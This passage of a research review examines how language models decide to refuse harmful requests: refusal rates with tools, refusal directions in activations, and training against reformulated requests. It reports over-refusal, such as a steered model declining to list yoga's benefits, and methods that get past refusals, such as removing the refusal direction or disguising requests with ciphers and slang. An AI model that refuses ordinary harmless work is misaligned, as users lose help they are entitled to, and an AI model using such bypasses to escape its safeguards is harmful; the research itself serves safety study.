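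Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, provide a better test. They took harmful requests from AgentHarm, a public set of tasks for agents, and kept their text fixed while changing the instructions and tools around them. Here are the refusal rates for four of their eight models, including those with the largest and smallest falls:

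| Model | Ordinary chat | Agent instructions, no tools | Tools visible, told to reply in words | Tools visible, told to act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 94.1% | 96.3% | 55.1% | 9.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 96.8% | 96.9% | 81.1% | 29.5% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 89.2% | 97.4% | 71.5% | 60.7% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 93.5% | 94.0% | 87.1% | 78.0% |

Telling a model that it was an agent had little effect on refusal. Showing it the tools lowered refusal in all eight models, even when the model was instructed to answer in words, and telling it to act lowered refusal further. The wording of the request stayed the same throughout, so it can't explain these differences.

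The scoring probably doesn't explain the fall in refusals either. In the two columns with tools, any response without the relevant call counted as a refusal, even a harmful answer in plain text, so the true fall may be larger. A more serious doubt is that a chat model can't send an email or open a file, and some of its refusals may reflect that inability. The same doubt applies to *Behavior Beyond Text*. Its harmless chat requests don't rule this out, because a model can answer a question such as how doctors treat mild asthma without access to records.

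### A weaker signal for refusal

Rodríguez and colleagues could read from the models' activations whether a request was harmful, with or without tools. This is evidence against the idea that models refuse less with tools because they no longer register the harm. But a request had to register as considerably more harmful for the models to refuse it with tools than in chat.

Gupta and colleagues measured activation along a refusal direction just before each model began its response. On harmful requests, this activation was weaker with tools than in chat in all five models except Llama. In every model, it also tended to be weaker in runs with an unsafe call. When one run with an unsafe call and one without were picked at random, activation was weaker in the unsafe run 76 to 86 percent of the time, depending on the model.

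To see whether the weak signal causes the calls, they restored it to its level in the matching chat request:

| Model | Unsafe calls that this prevented | Share of the remaining calls that were unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 13% | 96% |
| Mistral-7B | 20% | 93% |
| Qwen3-14B | 24% | 89% |
| Command R 7B | 34% | 92% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 90% | 80% |

Restoring the signal fixed most of the problem only in Gemma, which had made few unsafe calls to begin with. Where it worked, the model usually stopped calling tools for that request instead of making a safer call. In Mistral and Llama, strengthening the signal further until nearly all unsafe calls disappeared also removed 87 to 90 percent of calls on harmless requests. The signal therefore seems to affect whether a model acts at all more than how safely it acts.

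The direction also may not represent refusal in every model. Removing it made Qwen and Gemma refuse harmful chat requests more often, although removing a refusal direction would be expected to make them refuse less often.

### Training on written refusals alone

Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026) ran a small pilot, reported in *Before Retrieval Begins*, to test whether written refusals and tool calls are entirely separate behaviours, in which case training on one would leave the other unchanged. They gave seven open models of 3 to 12 billion parameters a single tool that fetches a web page. The harmful requests were to use a given page for a harmful purpose, and the harmless ones were to summarise the same page.

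Before any training, 33.6 percent of the models' tool calls on harmful requests came with a written refusal in the same turn. The models had not yet seen the page, so these refusals can't have been reactions to its contents, as some in *Mind the GAP* might have been.

However, the task did affect whether the models called the tool. Nawal and colleagues split requests into a topic, an operation and a detail. In "explain how to build a kite, step by step", these would be the kite, explaining how to build it, and "step by step". Replacing a harmful operation with a neutral one such as "discuss" changed the rate of calls by 19 percentage points on average, compared with 8 for the topic and 7 for the detail. Six of the models also fetched the page almost every time when the request kept the harmful topic but had a protective or educational aim. Changing the operation also changes the words, so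 this isn't a clean test of meaning, but it shows that the models weren't reacting to the topic alone.

For the pilot, the researchers fine-tuned each model on 80 harmful requests with written refusals and 80 ordinary instructions with helpful answers. None of the examples contained a tool call. The table shows how often each model fetched the page before and after training. To calculate the harm gap, the researchers counted a request as refused whenever the model did not fetch the page.

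| Model | Harmful: before | Harmful: after | Harmless: before | Harmless: after | Harm gap: before | Harm gap: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 89.9% | 28.4% | 100% | 95.9% | 0.10 | 0.68 |
| Hermes-3-8B | 84.5% | 29.7% | 99.7% | 94.9% | 0.15 | 0.65 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 70.3% | 50.7% | 100% | 99.0% | 0.30 | 0.48 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 64.2% | 28.0% | 100% | 80.7% | 0.36 | 0.53 |
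| Qwen2.5-7B | 69.6% | 99.0% | 99.3% | 100% | 0.30 | 0.01 |
| Granite-3.1-8B | 44.3% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0.56 | 0.00 |
| Mistral-7B | 7.8% | 0% | 95.3% | 0% | 0.88 | 0.00 |

In the first three models, learning to refuse in words made harmful tool calls much rarer and left harmless ones almost unchanged, so refusing in words and avoiding harmful tool calls must share something in these models. The same training broke the last three models. Granite and Mistral-7B stopped using the tool altogether, and Qwen produced repeated tool-call tokens.

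Each of the seven models was trained once, with the same settings, so the models that broke might not have done so with other settings. A model can also withhold a tool call without refusing the request. Before training, Mistral-7B rarely fetched a page for a harmful request, but it gave a harmful answer from memory on 64.5 percent of the requests where it made no call. Its initial harm gap of 0.88 therefore greatly overstates how well it refused harmful requests.

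### Why safe behaviour may be harder to generalize

Better training might make transfer more reliable. But in *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?*, Slutzky, Slor and colleagues (2026) argue that part of the difficulty would remain, because how to do a task safely depends on the task in a more complicated way than how to do it at all.

Suppose a drone has to fly to a target. If nothing is in the way, the drone flies nearly the same path to two nearby targets, so practice on one helps with the other. If there is a wall, the drone may have to pass it on the left to reach one target and on the right to reach the other. A small change in the task then requires a large change in behaviour, so practice on one target helps less with the other.

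The Lipschitz constant of a function measures this. For a function f that turns a task into a way of behaving, it is the largest value, over all pairs of tasks, of:

(difference between f(task 1) and f(task 2)) ÷ (difference between task 1 and task 2)

Earlier work links a higher constant to greater difficulty in generalizing from examples. Slutzky and colleagues compare the constants with and without safety in a simple system from control theory:

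next state = A × (state) + B × (action) + D × (disturbance)

A, B, D and R are fixed matrices. The task is the matrix Q, which sets how heavily to penalise each kind of departure from the desired state, while R sets how heavily to penalise acting. The controller K_unsafe(Q) does best when disturbances are random and average zero, and K_safe(Q) does best against the worst possible disturbances of limited total size.

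The proof makes three assumptions:

1. The system settles down quickly by itself. Formally, the size of A, written ‖A‖, is below a limit that depends on B and R.
2. A, B and D are symmetric, and they and R give the same result in whichever order one multiplies them. The problem then splits into separate one-dimensional problems.
3. In at least one of the one-dimensional problems that the bound relies on, both A and the disturbance have some effect.

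Under these assumptions:

Lip(K_safe) ≥ α³ ÷ [‖A‖ × (2 + 4‖B‖²‖R⁻¹‖)] × Lip(K_unsafe)

α, which is at most 1, measures how closely the largest effects of A and B and the smallest penalty on acting coincide in the same one-dimensional problem. If α, ‖B‖ and ‖R⁻¹‖ all equal 1, the multiplier is 1 ÷ (6‖A‖). With ‖A‖ at 0.05, the safe controller's constant is at least 3.3 times the unsafe one's. With ‖A‖ at 0.25, which the first assumption still allows, the multiplier is 0.67, and the theorem no longer shows that safety is harder. In simulations, the safe controller still had the higher constant in such cases and when the assumptions failed.

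Slutzky and colleagues then trained agents to imitate either a safe teacher or one that ignored safety. One agent was a small neural network that flew a simulated four-rotor drone to 30 targets in training and 10 new ones in testing. Safety meant either staying out of 25 forbidden zones or coping with disturbing forces of up to a fifth of the drone's weight. The other agent was a language model with 1 billion parameters that learned from GPT-5.2 how to create and update customer records. Its safety rules included warning the user before saving personal data or entering an email address that looked fake. The table shows how far the agents departed from their teachers, with drone and language-model errors on different scales.

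| Agent | Teacher | Error on tasks seen in training | Error on new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quadcopter | ignores safety | 0.33 | 24.8 |
| Quadcopter | avoids forbidden zones | 0.61 | 144.7 |
| Quadcopter | copes with disturbances | 0.71 | 194.2 |
| Language model | ignores safety | 15.8 | 16.9 |
| Language model | follows safety rules | 16.5 | 25.9 |

The language model learned both teachers about equally well on familiar tasks. On new tasks, its error rose by more than half with the safe teacher but barely at all with the unsafe one.

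None of this tests refusal directly. The errors measure distance from a teacher's behaviour, not harm done, and the agents learned only by imitation. Refusal still seems likely to have the same problem, because changing one word of a request, such as the recipient of a medical file, can turn a tool call the agent should make into one it should refuse. This distinction is easier to learn if the model's activations already place the two requests far apart, because its behaviour then doesn't have to change as abruptly between them. Slutzky and colleagues suggest looking for such representations instead of only training on more tasks.

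### Checking tool names or checking meaning

Developers can also have separate software check each tool call before it runs. In *Owner-Harm*, Zhang and Jiang (2026) compared two kinds of checker on two sets of tools. The first checker was their own system, built around 46 fixed rules that look for particular tools, commands and other known patterns. The second was a general language model, which they asked whether an action could harm the user.

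The rules drew on AgentHarm, where agents run scripts and read files. The new tools came from AgentDojo, which tests whether planted instructions can divert an agent from its user's task. These tools can, for example, send money, send email and update a calendar.

| Checker | Harmful tasks caught: AgentHarm | Harmful tasks caught: AgentDojo |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | 100% | 3.7% (1 of 27) |
| General language model | 62.7% | 59.3% (16 of 27) |

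The rules worked perfectly on the tools they were written for but were almost useless on the others, much like a model that refuses based on a trigger word. Adding a language-model check raised the AgentDojo figure only to 4 of 27. The general model missed more than the rules did on AgentHarm and flagged 16 percent of harmless tasks there, but it performed about equally well on both sets of tools.

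The comparison gives the language model an advantage, however. On AgentDojo, it had a description of what the planted instruction was meant to achieve, whereas a checker in use would have only the call. Because there were only 27 tasks, its true rate could also be anywhere from about 41 to 75 percent. In a smaller trial, Zhang and Jiang gave it only the tool's name and the details of the call, and it caught 30.0 percent of the AgentHarm tasks and 8.3 percent of the AgentDojo ones. A payment to a stranger's account looks the same whether the user or an attacker asked for it, so a checker that judges meaning also needs to know what the user wanted.

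## What refusal reads inside the model

A checker outside the model can examine only the request or the tool call, but researchers with access to the model's activations can look for the signal that its refusals depend on. They say refusal "reads" a signal if changing the signal changes whether the model refuses. The signal might be an alarming word, a general impression of harm, or a fuller representation of the requested task. Refusal can follow the task only if the signal it reads also follows the task.

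### Computing a refusal direction

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, set out the method that many later studies use. They compared each model's activations on 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests:

r = (average activation on harmful requests) − (average activation on harmless requests)

This example uses invented activations of only two numbers each:

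| Request | Activation | Score along r |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful 1 | (5, 6) | 7.8 |
| Harmful 2 | (7, 6) | 9.0 |
| Harmful 3 | (6, 9) | 10.8 |
| Harmless 1 | (2, 2) | 2.8 |
| Harmless 2 | (4, 3) | 4.8 |
| Harmless 3 | (3, 4) | 5.0 |

The harmful requests average (6, 7) and the harmless ones (3, 3), so r is (3, 4). Its length is 5, and dividing r by 5 gives (0.6, 0.8), an arrow of length 1 pointing the same way. A request's score is 0.6 times its first number plus 0.8 times its second. Harmful 2, for example, scores 4.2 + 4.8 = 9.0.

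Adding r to Harmless 2 moves it from (4, 3) to (7, 7), which scores 9.8, well inside the harmful range. To remove the direction from Harmful 2, we subtract 9.0 × (0.6, 0.8), or (5.4, 7.2). That leaves (1.6, −1.2), which scores 0. The subtraction doesn't change the activation's component at right angles to r, so any information stored there is kept.

In a real model, this calculation can be done in many places, so Arditi and colleagues computed a candidate direction at every layer and at each template token. Template tokens are the fixed markers that follow the user's text and open the model's turn. The team kept the candidate that best controlled refusal on a separate set of requests while changing little else.

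### What adding and removing it showed

The study covered 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. They normally refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, but largely stopped refusing when the researchers removed the direction. When the researchers added it, the models refused harmless requests. One model declined to list the health benefits of yoga because yoga "can be dangerous and potentially harmful".

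This is strong evidence about what produces refusal, but it doesn't show what refusal responds to. One assistant might refuse because it saw the word "multiply" and another because it recognised a multiplication task, and both could have a refusal direction that passes Arditi and colleagues' tests. Similarly, you can show that a wire controls a smoke alarm's siren by cutting it to silence the siren and putting current through it to set the siren off, but still not know whether the alarm detects smoke, heat or steam.

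The yoga reply is ambiguous for the same reason. The added direction may have led the model to represent yoga as dangerous and therefore refuse, or it may have made the model refuse and then supply a reason.

### Harmfulness and refusal at different tokens

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, found a way to tell these possibilities apart. They compared activations at the last token of the user's instruction with those at the last token of the whole prompt, which includes the template tokens that follow the instruction. The complete request is available to the model at both points, so any difference comes from further processing.

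Researchers formed two reference groups from requests that a model had handled correctly, one of harmful requests it refused and one of harmless requests it answered. They then checked which group the requests it had handled incorrectly resembled.

| Mistake | Resembles, at the last token of the instruction | Resembles, at the last token of the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Answered a harmful request | harmful requests | answered requests |
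| Refused a harmless request | harmless requests | refused requests |

Activations at the end of the instruction therefore group by harmfulness, and those at the end of the prompt group by what the model is about to do. Zhao and colleagues took a harmfulness direction from the first of these positions and a refusal direction from the second. *HARC* (2026) uses the same two positions.

The grouping alone doesn't rule out that the later activations also represent harm. The model might change its assessment of the harm between the two tokens, and the later activations would then represent that mistaken assessment. Adding either direction to a harmless request makes the model refuse, so this test can't distinguish the two directions either.

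### The reply-inversion test

To separate harm from refusal, Zhao and colleagues designed a test in which recognizing harm and refusing would require opposite answers. They added a question to each request asking whether it could cause harm, and the model had to answer "Certainly" if so and "No" if not. A harmful request normally leads to a negative reply, but here it should lead to an affirmative one.

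| Direction added to a harmless request | Effect without the question | Answer to the question |
|---|---|---|
| None | the model helps | "No" |
| Harmfulness | the model refuses | changes to "Certainly" |
| Refusal | the model refuses | generally stays "No" |

The result for the harmfulness direction is convincing, because a direction that only made the model decline would not make it say "Certainly". The result for the refusal direction is less clear, because "No" could mean that the request is harmless or begin a refusal. In an online discussion of *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, one of its authors wrote that the model may ignore the question and decline, though it sometimes still answers something like "No".

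Reblitz-Richardson (2026) later tried to repeat the test in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, with mixed results. Adding a harmfulness direction reversed 33 percent of Qwen2.5-14B's answers. It also reversed 23 percent of Llama-3.1-8B's answers at first, but none in a stricter comparison with random directions of the same size.

### A detector built on the harmfulness signal

If a model can represent a request as harmful and still answer it, developers can use that representation to detect harmful requests. Zhao and colleagues built a detector called Latent Guard, which checks whether a request's activation is closer to those of harmful requests or harmless ones. For the model Qwen2, it identified 75 percent of harmful requests that used persuasion, compared with 17.8 percent for the guard model Llama Guard 3. Latent Guard also did well at recognizing harmless requests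 that a model had wrongly refused, so it was not simply flagging everything.

The signal is also hard to train away. When Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned models to accept harmful requests, the models' internal assessment of harm barely changed.

These experiments establish that harmfulness and refusal can vary separately inside the model. The requests that Zhao and colleagues used to define the two groups were all straightforward, so the experiments don't establish that the harmfulness signal persists when the same task is written in another notation or language.

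### How much of the moral representation refusal uses

Models represent more about right and wrong than a single harm score. Reblitz-Richardson asked how much of this information models use when they refuse requests. Reblitz-Richardson first located a moral representation, a set of directions that separate morally loaded short stories, fables and everyday statements from neutral ones. The experiment then used 42 pairs of matched requests, 23 from a first run and 19 from a replication. A pair might consist of a request for help stealing from an employer and one for help handling the employer's money honestly.

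The main experiment, on the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3, had four steps:

1. Run the model on both requests in a pair.
2. Copy part of the activation from one run into the other.
3. Measure how far this moves the model's refusal score, and how far it moves a second score for moral approval or disapproval.
4. Repeat with a larger part of the moral representation.

The result at each size is a fraction:

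transfer = (shift from copying only that part) ÷ (shift from copying everything)

| Moral directions copied | Transfer to moral judgment | Transfer to refusal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| 3 | 0.46 | 0.27 |
| 8 | 0.59 | 0.22 |
| 16 | 0.66 | 0.24 |

Moral judgment kept drawing on more of the representation as the copied part grew. Refusal stopped at about a quarter. Reblitz-Richardson describes the pattern as a ceiling:

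refusal transfer ≈ the smaller of 0.25 and the judgment transfer

Copying a single harm direction changed refusal by 0.33, at least as much as copying all 16 moral directions together. Reblitz-Richardson concludes that refusal in this model depends on a narrow harm signal and is unaffected by most of the moral content the model uses for judgment.

The table also shows that copying all 16 directions reproduced only 24 percent of the full shift, so most of refusal's input must lie outside the moral representation, in the rest of the activation. This is partly because the harm direction itself lies largely outside the moral representation. A request can register as harmful without activating much of what the model uses to judge a story about greed or kindness.

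But the harm direction accounts for only a third of the full shift in refusal between two matched requests. The rest is unidentified. Some of it could come from wording, since a harmful request and its harmless partner can't use exactly the same words.

The sample is also small. The 95 percent interval for refusal at 16 directions runs from 0.13 to 0.41, and an interval for the gap between judgment and refusal includes zero. The scores come from measurements inside the model, not from actual refusals. Olmo 3 refused only about 17 percent of the requests rated worst on the study's scale of harmful intent, so there was little refusal behaviour to study.

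### Why Llama differs

Reblitz-Richardson ran a similar test on Llama-3.1-8B and found no such ceiling. At layer 12, copying the moral representation gave a transfer of 0.85 to refusal and 0.79 to judgment, while the harm direction alone gave 0.59. Llama's refusal therefore draws on about as much moral content as its judgment does. Removing the refusal direction also lowered Llama's accuracy on moral judgments from 75 to 60 percent, but it made almost no difference in Olmo 3.

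Refusal also becomes fixed earlier in Llama. Copying in harmless content lowered its refusal score below layer 16 but no longer did so at layer 16, where copying in harmful content still raised it. This need not be a problem for requests whose meaning emerges late. Only refusals seem to become fixed, so harm that Llama detects by layer 16 can still raise the score.

Nobody knows why the two models differ, because their developers used different training data and methods. The other two models are harder to classify. Refusal in Qwen2.5-7B seemed to depend on more than the harm signal, but 19 pairs were too few to tell how much more. In OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, the refusal direction resembled a harm direction, but Reblitz-Richardson did not run the copying test on it.

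### What each stage of training contributes

Models seem to learn the concept of harm from pretraining text, and post-training then links it to refusal. In Olmo 3, the moral representation was almost complete by the end of pretraining. Fine-tuning rotated it by about 40 degrees, and later stages left it unchanged. The refusal direction, by contrast, barely resembled anything in the base model, with a cosine similarity of only 0.155 (out of a possible 1) to its nearest equivalent there.

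Weng, He and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses*, found a similar division in 18 pairs of base and chat models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. In each layer of these models, attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and then a block called an MLP processes each token separately. Weng and colleagues measured how well a simple classifier could tell harmful from harmless requests using the output of each part, and how much that output favoured refusal words such as "sorry" over words that begin a helpful answer.

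Post-training strengthened the MLPs' push towards refusal words on harmful requests in all 18 pairs. It also concentrated that push near the end of the network, with the last quarter of the layers supplying 64 percent of it, up from 23 percent before post-training. Post-training did not consistently make harm easier to detect.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced this link in one deployed model, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. They broke its activations down into features, components that each respond to a recognisable concept, and followed how some features activate others. One test request was for an advertisement recommending two household cleaning products be used together. Each product is safe alone, but the mixture gives off a toxic gas, so the model had to infer the harm.

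Lindsey and colleagues found that, across many requests, features for particular dangers, such as a type of hacking tool, feed into more general features that respond to harmful requests of many kinds. These general features activate refusal features, which make the model begin with "I", as in "I apologize". The specific features mostly respond to ordinary text of the kind found in pretraining, while the general ones typically respond when a user asks an assistant for something. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learns about the separate dangers in pretraining and that fine-tuning connects them. They also warn that their method gives a satisfying account of only about a quarter of the prompts they try.

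*Finding Features Causally Upstream of Refusal* reports the same kind of link in the much smaller Gemma 2 2B. Strengthening an "infectious disease" feature made the model refuse a borderline request about laboratory work, and the refusal matched the feature's subject.

This wiring suggests a mechanism for mismatched generalization: post-training may connect harm to refusal only for the forms in its examples.

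### One refusal direction or several

A model may refuse a request because it is dangerous, because the model lacks the information, or because the task requires a body. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed a separate direction for each of 11 categories of refusal. In Gemma 2 9B, most pairs of directions had a cosine similarity of only 0.4 to 0.6, and some were almost at right angles.

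Yet adding any of these directions had nearly the same effect on how often a model refused. As the researchers increased the strength of the added direction, refusals of harmful and harmless requests rose together. The directions differed mainly in the style of refusal they produced, from citing a policy to asking for missing details. Removing the safety direction nearly eliminated safety refusals, but models still declined about 30 to 50 percent of the requests that were incomplete or beyond their abilities. Arditi and colleagues' single direction therefore explains safety refusals well but doesn't fully explain refusal in general.

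Adding a single direction can also change how a model words a refusal without changing whether it refuses. Khindkar and Povarova (2026), in *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable*, asked Gemma 2 9B about its hidden instructions. The model normally declines to reveal them by describing itself as a language model. When they added the direction for harmful content, the model still declined, but its use of words such as "harmful" and "illegal" rose from 2.6 to 10.4 per 100 tokens. Random directions of the same size did not have this effect.

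A related test strengthened features linked to harmful content while the model answered 50 harmless questions. The model refused 8 of them and once described learning Spanish as "potentially dangerous". This helps explain the yoga reply. A direction can produce talk of danger along with the refusal, so a model that talks about danger has not necessarily judged the request to be dangerous. The tests used few prompts, and the one on hidden instructions used only 10.

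### Harm or grammatical form

Another objection is that these directions may not track harm at all, because a difference of averages captures every way two groups of requests differ. In the two-number example, suppose the first number recorded harm and the second recorded how much a sentence resembles a command. The direction (3, 4) would then depend more on grammar than on harm. Arditi and colleagues took their harmful requests from safety test sets and their harmless ones from a general collection, so the two groups may well have differed in style as well as in harm.

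An experiment on nine small models illustrates the worry that refusal training follows wording rather than the task. It used 20 sets of four sentences. Each set had a harmful subject and a neutral one, both written as a command and as a statement. Along one direction inside the models, grammatical form had an effect size of 0.638 on a scale from 0 to 1, while content had an effect size of only 0.083. The neutral sentence usually scored higher than its harmful partner.

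That result doesn't refute Arditi and colleagues, because the direction was calculated differently. It came from comparing stock phrases such as "I can't" and "Of course" rather than harmful and harmless requests, and nobody checked whether adding or removing it changed refusal. Grammatical form also alters activations so much that commands and statements may differ along almost any direction. A second direction, built from pairs of commands that differed in one word, also tracked grammar more than content, but nobody tested its effect on refusal either.

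The underlying concern is still sound. *Causal Localization of the Refusal Direction in Audio Language Models* (2026) avoids calling its direction a pure measure of harmfulness because its harmless prompts differ from the harmful ones in form. Researchers can reduce this problem by matching the two groups closely, as Reblitz-Richardson did, or by subtracting the average for each form before comparing harmful and harmless requests. Rodríguez and colleagues used the second method in their study of tools because otherwise their harm direction would have partly measured the difference between chat and tool use.

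### Recognising harm without refusing

A model may answer a harmful request even when the harm is detectable in its internal state. *SafeDepth* (Li and Harris, 2026) studied versions of Llama 3 8B that skip some layers to save computation. At layer 16 of 32, a simple classifier could already tell harmful from harmless requests with a score of 0.946, where guessing would give 0.5. But of 200 harmful requests, 62 got a harmful answer even though they still registered as harmful at layer 20.

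Li and Harris changed one layer at a time to test whether later layers matter. In six cases, skipping a single later layer turned a refusal into a harmful answer. In one case, restoring a skipped layer turned a harmful answer into a refusal. Another 170 refusals stayed the same, so most refusals don't depend on any one layer. Because these experiments changed the model's normal computation, the figure of 62 in 200 isn't a failure rate for ordinary models.

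They also copied a layer-16 activation from a request about exploiting security flaws into a request for a tutorial on fixing them. The model first wrote that it could not provide tutorials, then outlined how to fix the flaws. The copied activation carried over some tendency to refuse but did not replace the task.

Timing mattered as well. Li and Harris restored all the skipped layers either while the model read the prompt or while it wrote the answer:

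| Skipped layers restored | Harmful answers (WildJailbreak) | Harmless questions refused (XSTest) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.7% | 12.0% |
| While reading the prompt | 9.6% | 27.6% |
| While writing the answer | 36.4% | 4.8% |
| Both | 7.6% | 7.2% |

Most of the protection against harmful requests came from processing the prompt, before the model had written anything. But restoring the layers only during that phase also made the model refuse more harmless questions. It needed them restored during both prompt processing and writing to refuse harmful requests and still answer harmless ones well.

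Other evidence points to the same split between recognising a harmful request and refusing it. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) argues that this split explains unsafe answers in languages with little training text. In the study of tools, requests still registered as harmful inside the models even when the models made the tool calls.

Weng and colleagues could detect harm throughout the written reasoning of six Qwen models, but the strong push towards refusal appeared only where the final answer began. A meaning worked out during reasoning could therefore still affect the decision. In *Beyond a Single Direction*, Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026) found that refusal in one reasoning model depends on the text of its reasoning as well as on its activations.

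### Three possible failures

When a model understands a request well enough to fulfil it but doesn't refuse, the failure could occur at three points. The harmfulness and refusal signals should look different in each case:

| Failure | Harmfulness signal at the end of the request | Harmfulness signal later | Refusal signal before the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm not represented | weak | weak | weak |
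| Harm represented too late | weak | strong | weak |
| Harm represented but not used | strong | strong | weak |

Weng and colleagues found signs of the first and third failures among disguised harmful requests. Some produced weak signals for both harm and refusal, while others kept a fairly strong harm signal but lost much of the refusal signal. Over-refusal can also begin at either point. In Weng and colleagues' models, harmless requests that were refused had stronger harm signals than those that were answered. Zhao and colleagues found that wrongly refused requests still looked harmless overall. Both findings could be true if wrongly refused requests look more harmful than most harmless ones but less harmful than truly harmful ones.

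Lindsey and colleagues report the clearest case of a model representing harm too late. They gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a harmful request whose subject it had to work out for itself. The model wrote the subject down without having represented the whole request, began to answer, and only then activated its features for harmful requests. It stopped at the start of the next sentence. When the researchers switched on the feature for the complete request earlier, the model could refuse immediately. Switching on features for the subject alone raised the chance of refusal to only 6 percent. This is one prompt in one model, but it is direct evidence that a model can refuse late because it was late to represent what the request meant.

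A model that doesn't represent the harm needs to learn to recognise it in that form. One that represents it too late needs more processing before it answers, or a way to stop once it has started. One that represents the harm without using it needs a stronger connection between that representation and refusal.

However, a weak harmfulness signal does not prove the first failure. Zhao and colleagues found that harmfulness directions vary with the kind of harm, and a direction computed from plain English requests might miss harm that a model represents differently in code. To rule that out, researchers would have to recompute the direction from matched harmful and harmless requests written in code.

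## Training on matched reformulations

Developers can use matched harmful and harmless requests for training as well as testing. If a model refuses a harmful request in English but answers it in French, adding harmful French requests to its refusal training works only if the training also includes French requests that the model should answer.

### Why the harmless requests matter

Suppose the developer of the string-reversal assistant finds that it reverses strings when asked in French. The table shows two ways to extend its training data and whether each of two rules would fit the new examples.

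| New French examples | Rule: refuse reversals | Rule: refuse French |
|---|---|---|
| 100 reversal requests, all refused | fits | fits |
| The same 100, plus 100 requests to count letters, all answered | fits | does not fit |

If trained only on the reversal requests, the assistant could learn to refuse every request in French, since the language is probably easier to detect than the task. Adding the letter-counting requests rules this out because French then no longer predicts refusal.

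*WildTeaming at Scale* applied this idea in 2024 by disguising harmless requests in the same ways as harmful ones. Each harmless request also needs a helpful reply to train on. *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (2026) gets these replies from the model itself, by sampling four answers to each disguised harmless request and keeping one that isn't a refusal. Its 8-billion-parameter model refused 17.5 percent of the time, and about 9 percent of requests dropped out because they produced no usable answer. If the refusals were spread randomly, the model would refuse all four times on only about one request in a thousand. It must therefore refuse some requests almost every time, so the method tends to lose the examples the model most needs.

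### Seven forms for every request

In *Refusing Intent, Not Form*, Wu, Tong and colleagues (2026) built a training set using a method they call wrapper-based intent-form augmentation (WIFA). They took 250 harmful requests from AdvBench and 500 harmless ones from Alpaca, and put each into the same seven forms, such as an academic setting, a work of fiction, or restrictions on how the model may answer. All versions of one request make up an "intent group". The seven forms gave 1,750 harmful and 3,500 harmless examples, and two plain versions of each harmful request brought the total to 5,750.

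The model learns to restate each reformulated request plainly, then give the reply it originally gave to the plain version. That reply is a refusal if the request is harmful and a helpful answer if it is harmless. Restating also puts the whole request in the model's context before it decides whether to refuse, which could help if it would otherwise represent the harm too late.

To see which parts of the method matter, Wu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on several versions of the data. They measured refusal of harmful requests on SORRY-Bench, averaged over five sets of reformulated requests: a simple cipher, logical appeals, misrepresentation, slang and technical terms. They measured over-refusal on OR-Bench's hard set, which is in plain text.

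| Training data | Reformulated harmful requests refused | Plain harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| No added training | 22.1% | 25.7% |
| Harmful requests only | 38.7% | 65.6% |
| Harmful, plus plain harmless | 40.8% | 72.7% |
| Harmful, plus harmless in the seven forms | 43.6% | 76.0% |
| Harmful, plus plain harmless, with restating | 47.5% | 52.9% |
| Full WIFA data | 63.6% | 69.7% |

Training on harmful requests alone more than doubled over-refusal, and adding harmless requests in the same forms did not bring it down. One likely reason is that the harmless requests, everyday instructions from Alpaca, matched the harmful ones only in form, while OR-Bench's questions are about sensitive subjects. The work on refusal triggers also found that harmless examples have to be close to the harmful ones in content. The study did not test whether the model refuses harmless requests in the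 seven forms, which is the error that training on matched forms should most directly prevent.

### A loss for consistency and selectivity

Wu and colleagues developed two ways to improve on this result. One, WIFA-Boost, adds a second round of fine-tuning on the same harmful examples and the 500 harmless requests in plain form. When the two rounds were reversed, the model refused only 22.2 percent of reformulated harmful requests, about the same as before any training.

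The other method, A-GCRT (anchored group-consistent refusal training), uses a refusal score. Just after the model restates the request, the score compares how strongly it favours tokens that begin refusals, such as "Sorry", with tokens that begin answers, such as "Sure". A positive score means that it leans towards refusing. Each training step samples three forms of one request and computes:

loss = (imitation error) + 0.3 × (variance of the three scores + anchor)

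anchor for a harmful request = max(0, 5 − mean score)

anchor for a harmless request = max(0, 5 + mean score)

Here are three illustrative sets of scores for a harmful request:

| Scores | Mean | Variance | Anchor | Variance + anchor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 1, −3 | 0 | 4.67 | 5 | 9.67 |
| 2, 2, 1 | 1.67 | 0.22 | 3.33 | 3.56 |
| −3, −3, −3 | −3 | 0 | 8 | 8 |

In the top row, the model leans towards refusing two forms and answering the third. The variance is (2² + 1² + (−3)²) ÷ 3 = 4.67. Raising the second score to 2 and the third to 1 nearly eliminates the variance and moves the mean towards refusal, so the penalty falls by almost two thirds. In the bottom row, the model treats all three forms alike but leans towards answering them. This error doesn't increase the variance term, but the anchor penalises it heavily.

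Refusal must be both consistent and selective to track the task. The variance term measures consistency, and the anchor pushes towards selectivity. On Qwen, over-refusal was 74.5 percent after training with only the variance term, 48.7 percent with only the anchor, and 17.4 percent with both.

One weakness is that the score depends only on how a reply begins. It rewards the stock openings that seemed to increase over-refusal in the experiments on reason-only replies.

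### Safety against over-refusal

The table shows how the two methods affected three models, using the same tests as before.

| Model | Harmful refused: before | Harmful refused: WIFA-Boost | Harmful refused: A-GCRT | Harmless refused: before | Harmless refused: WIFA-Boost | Harmless refused: A-GCRT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 22.1% | 63.7% | 46.7% | 25.7% | 56.0% | 17.4% |
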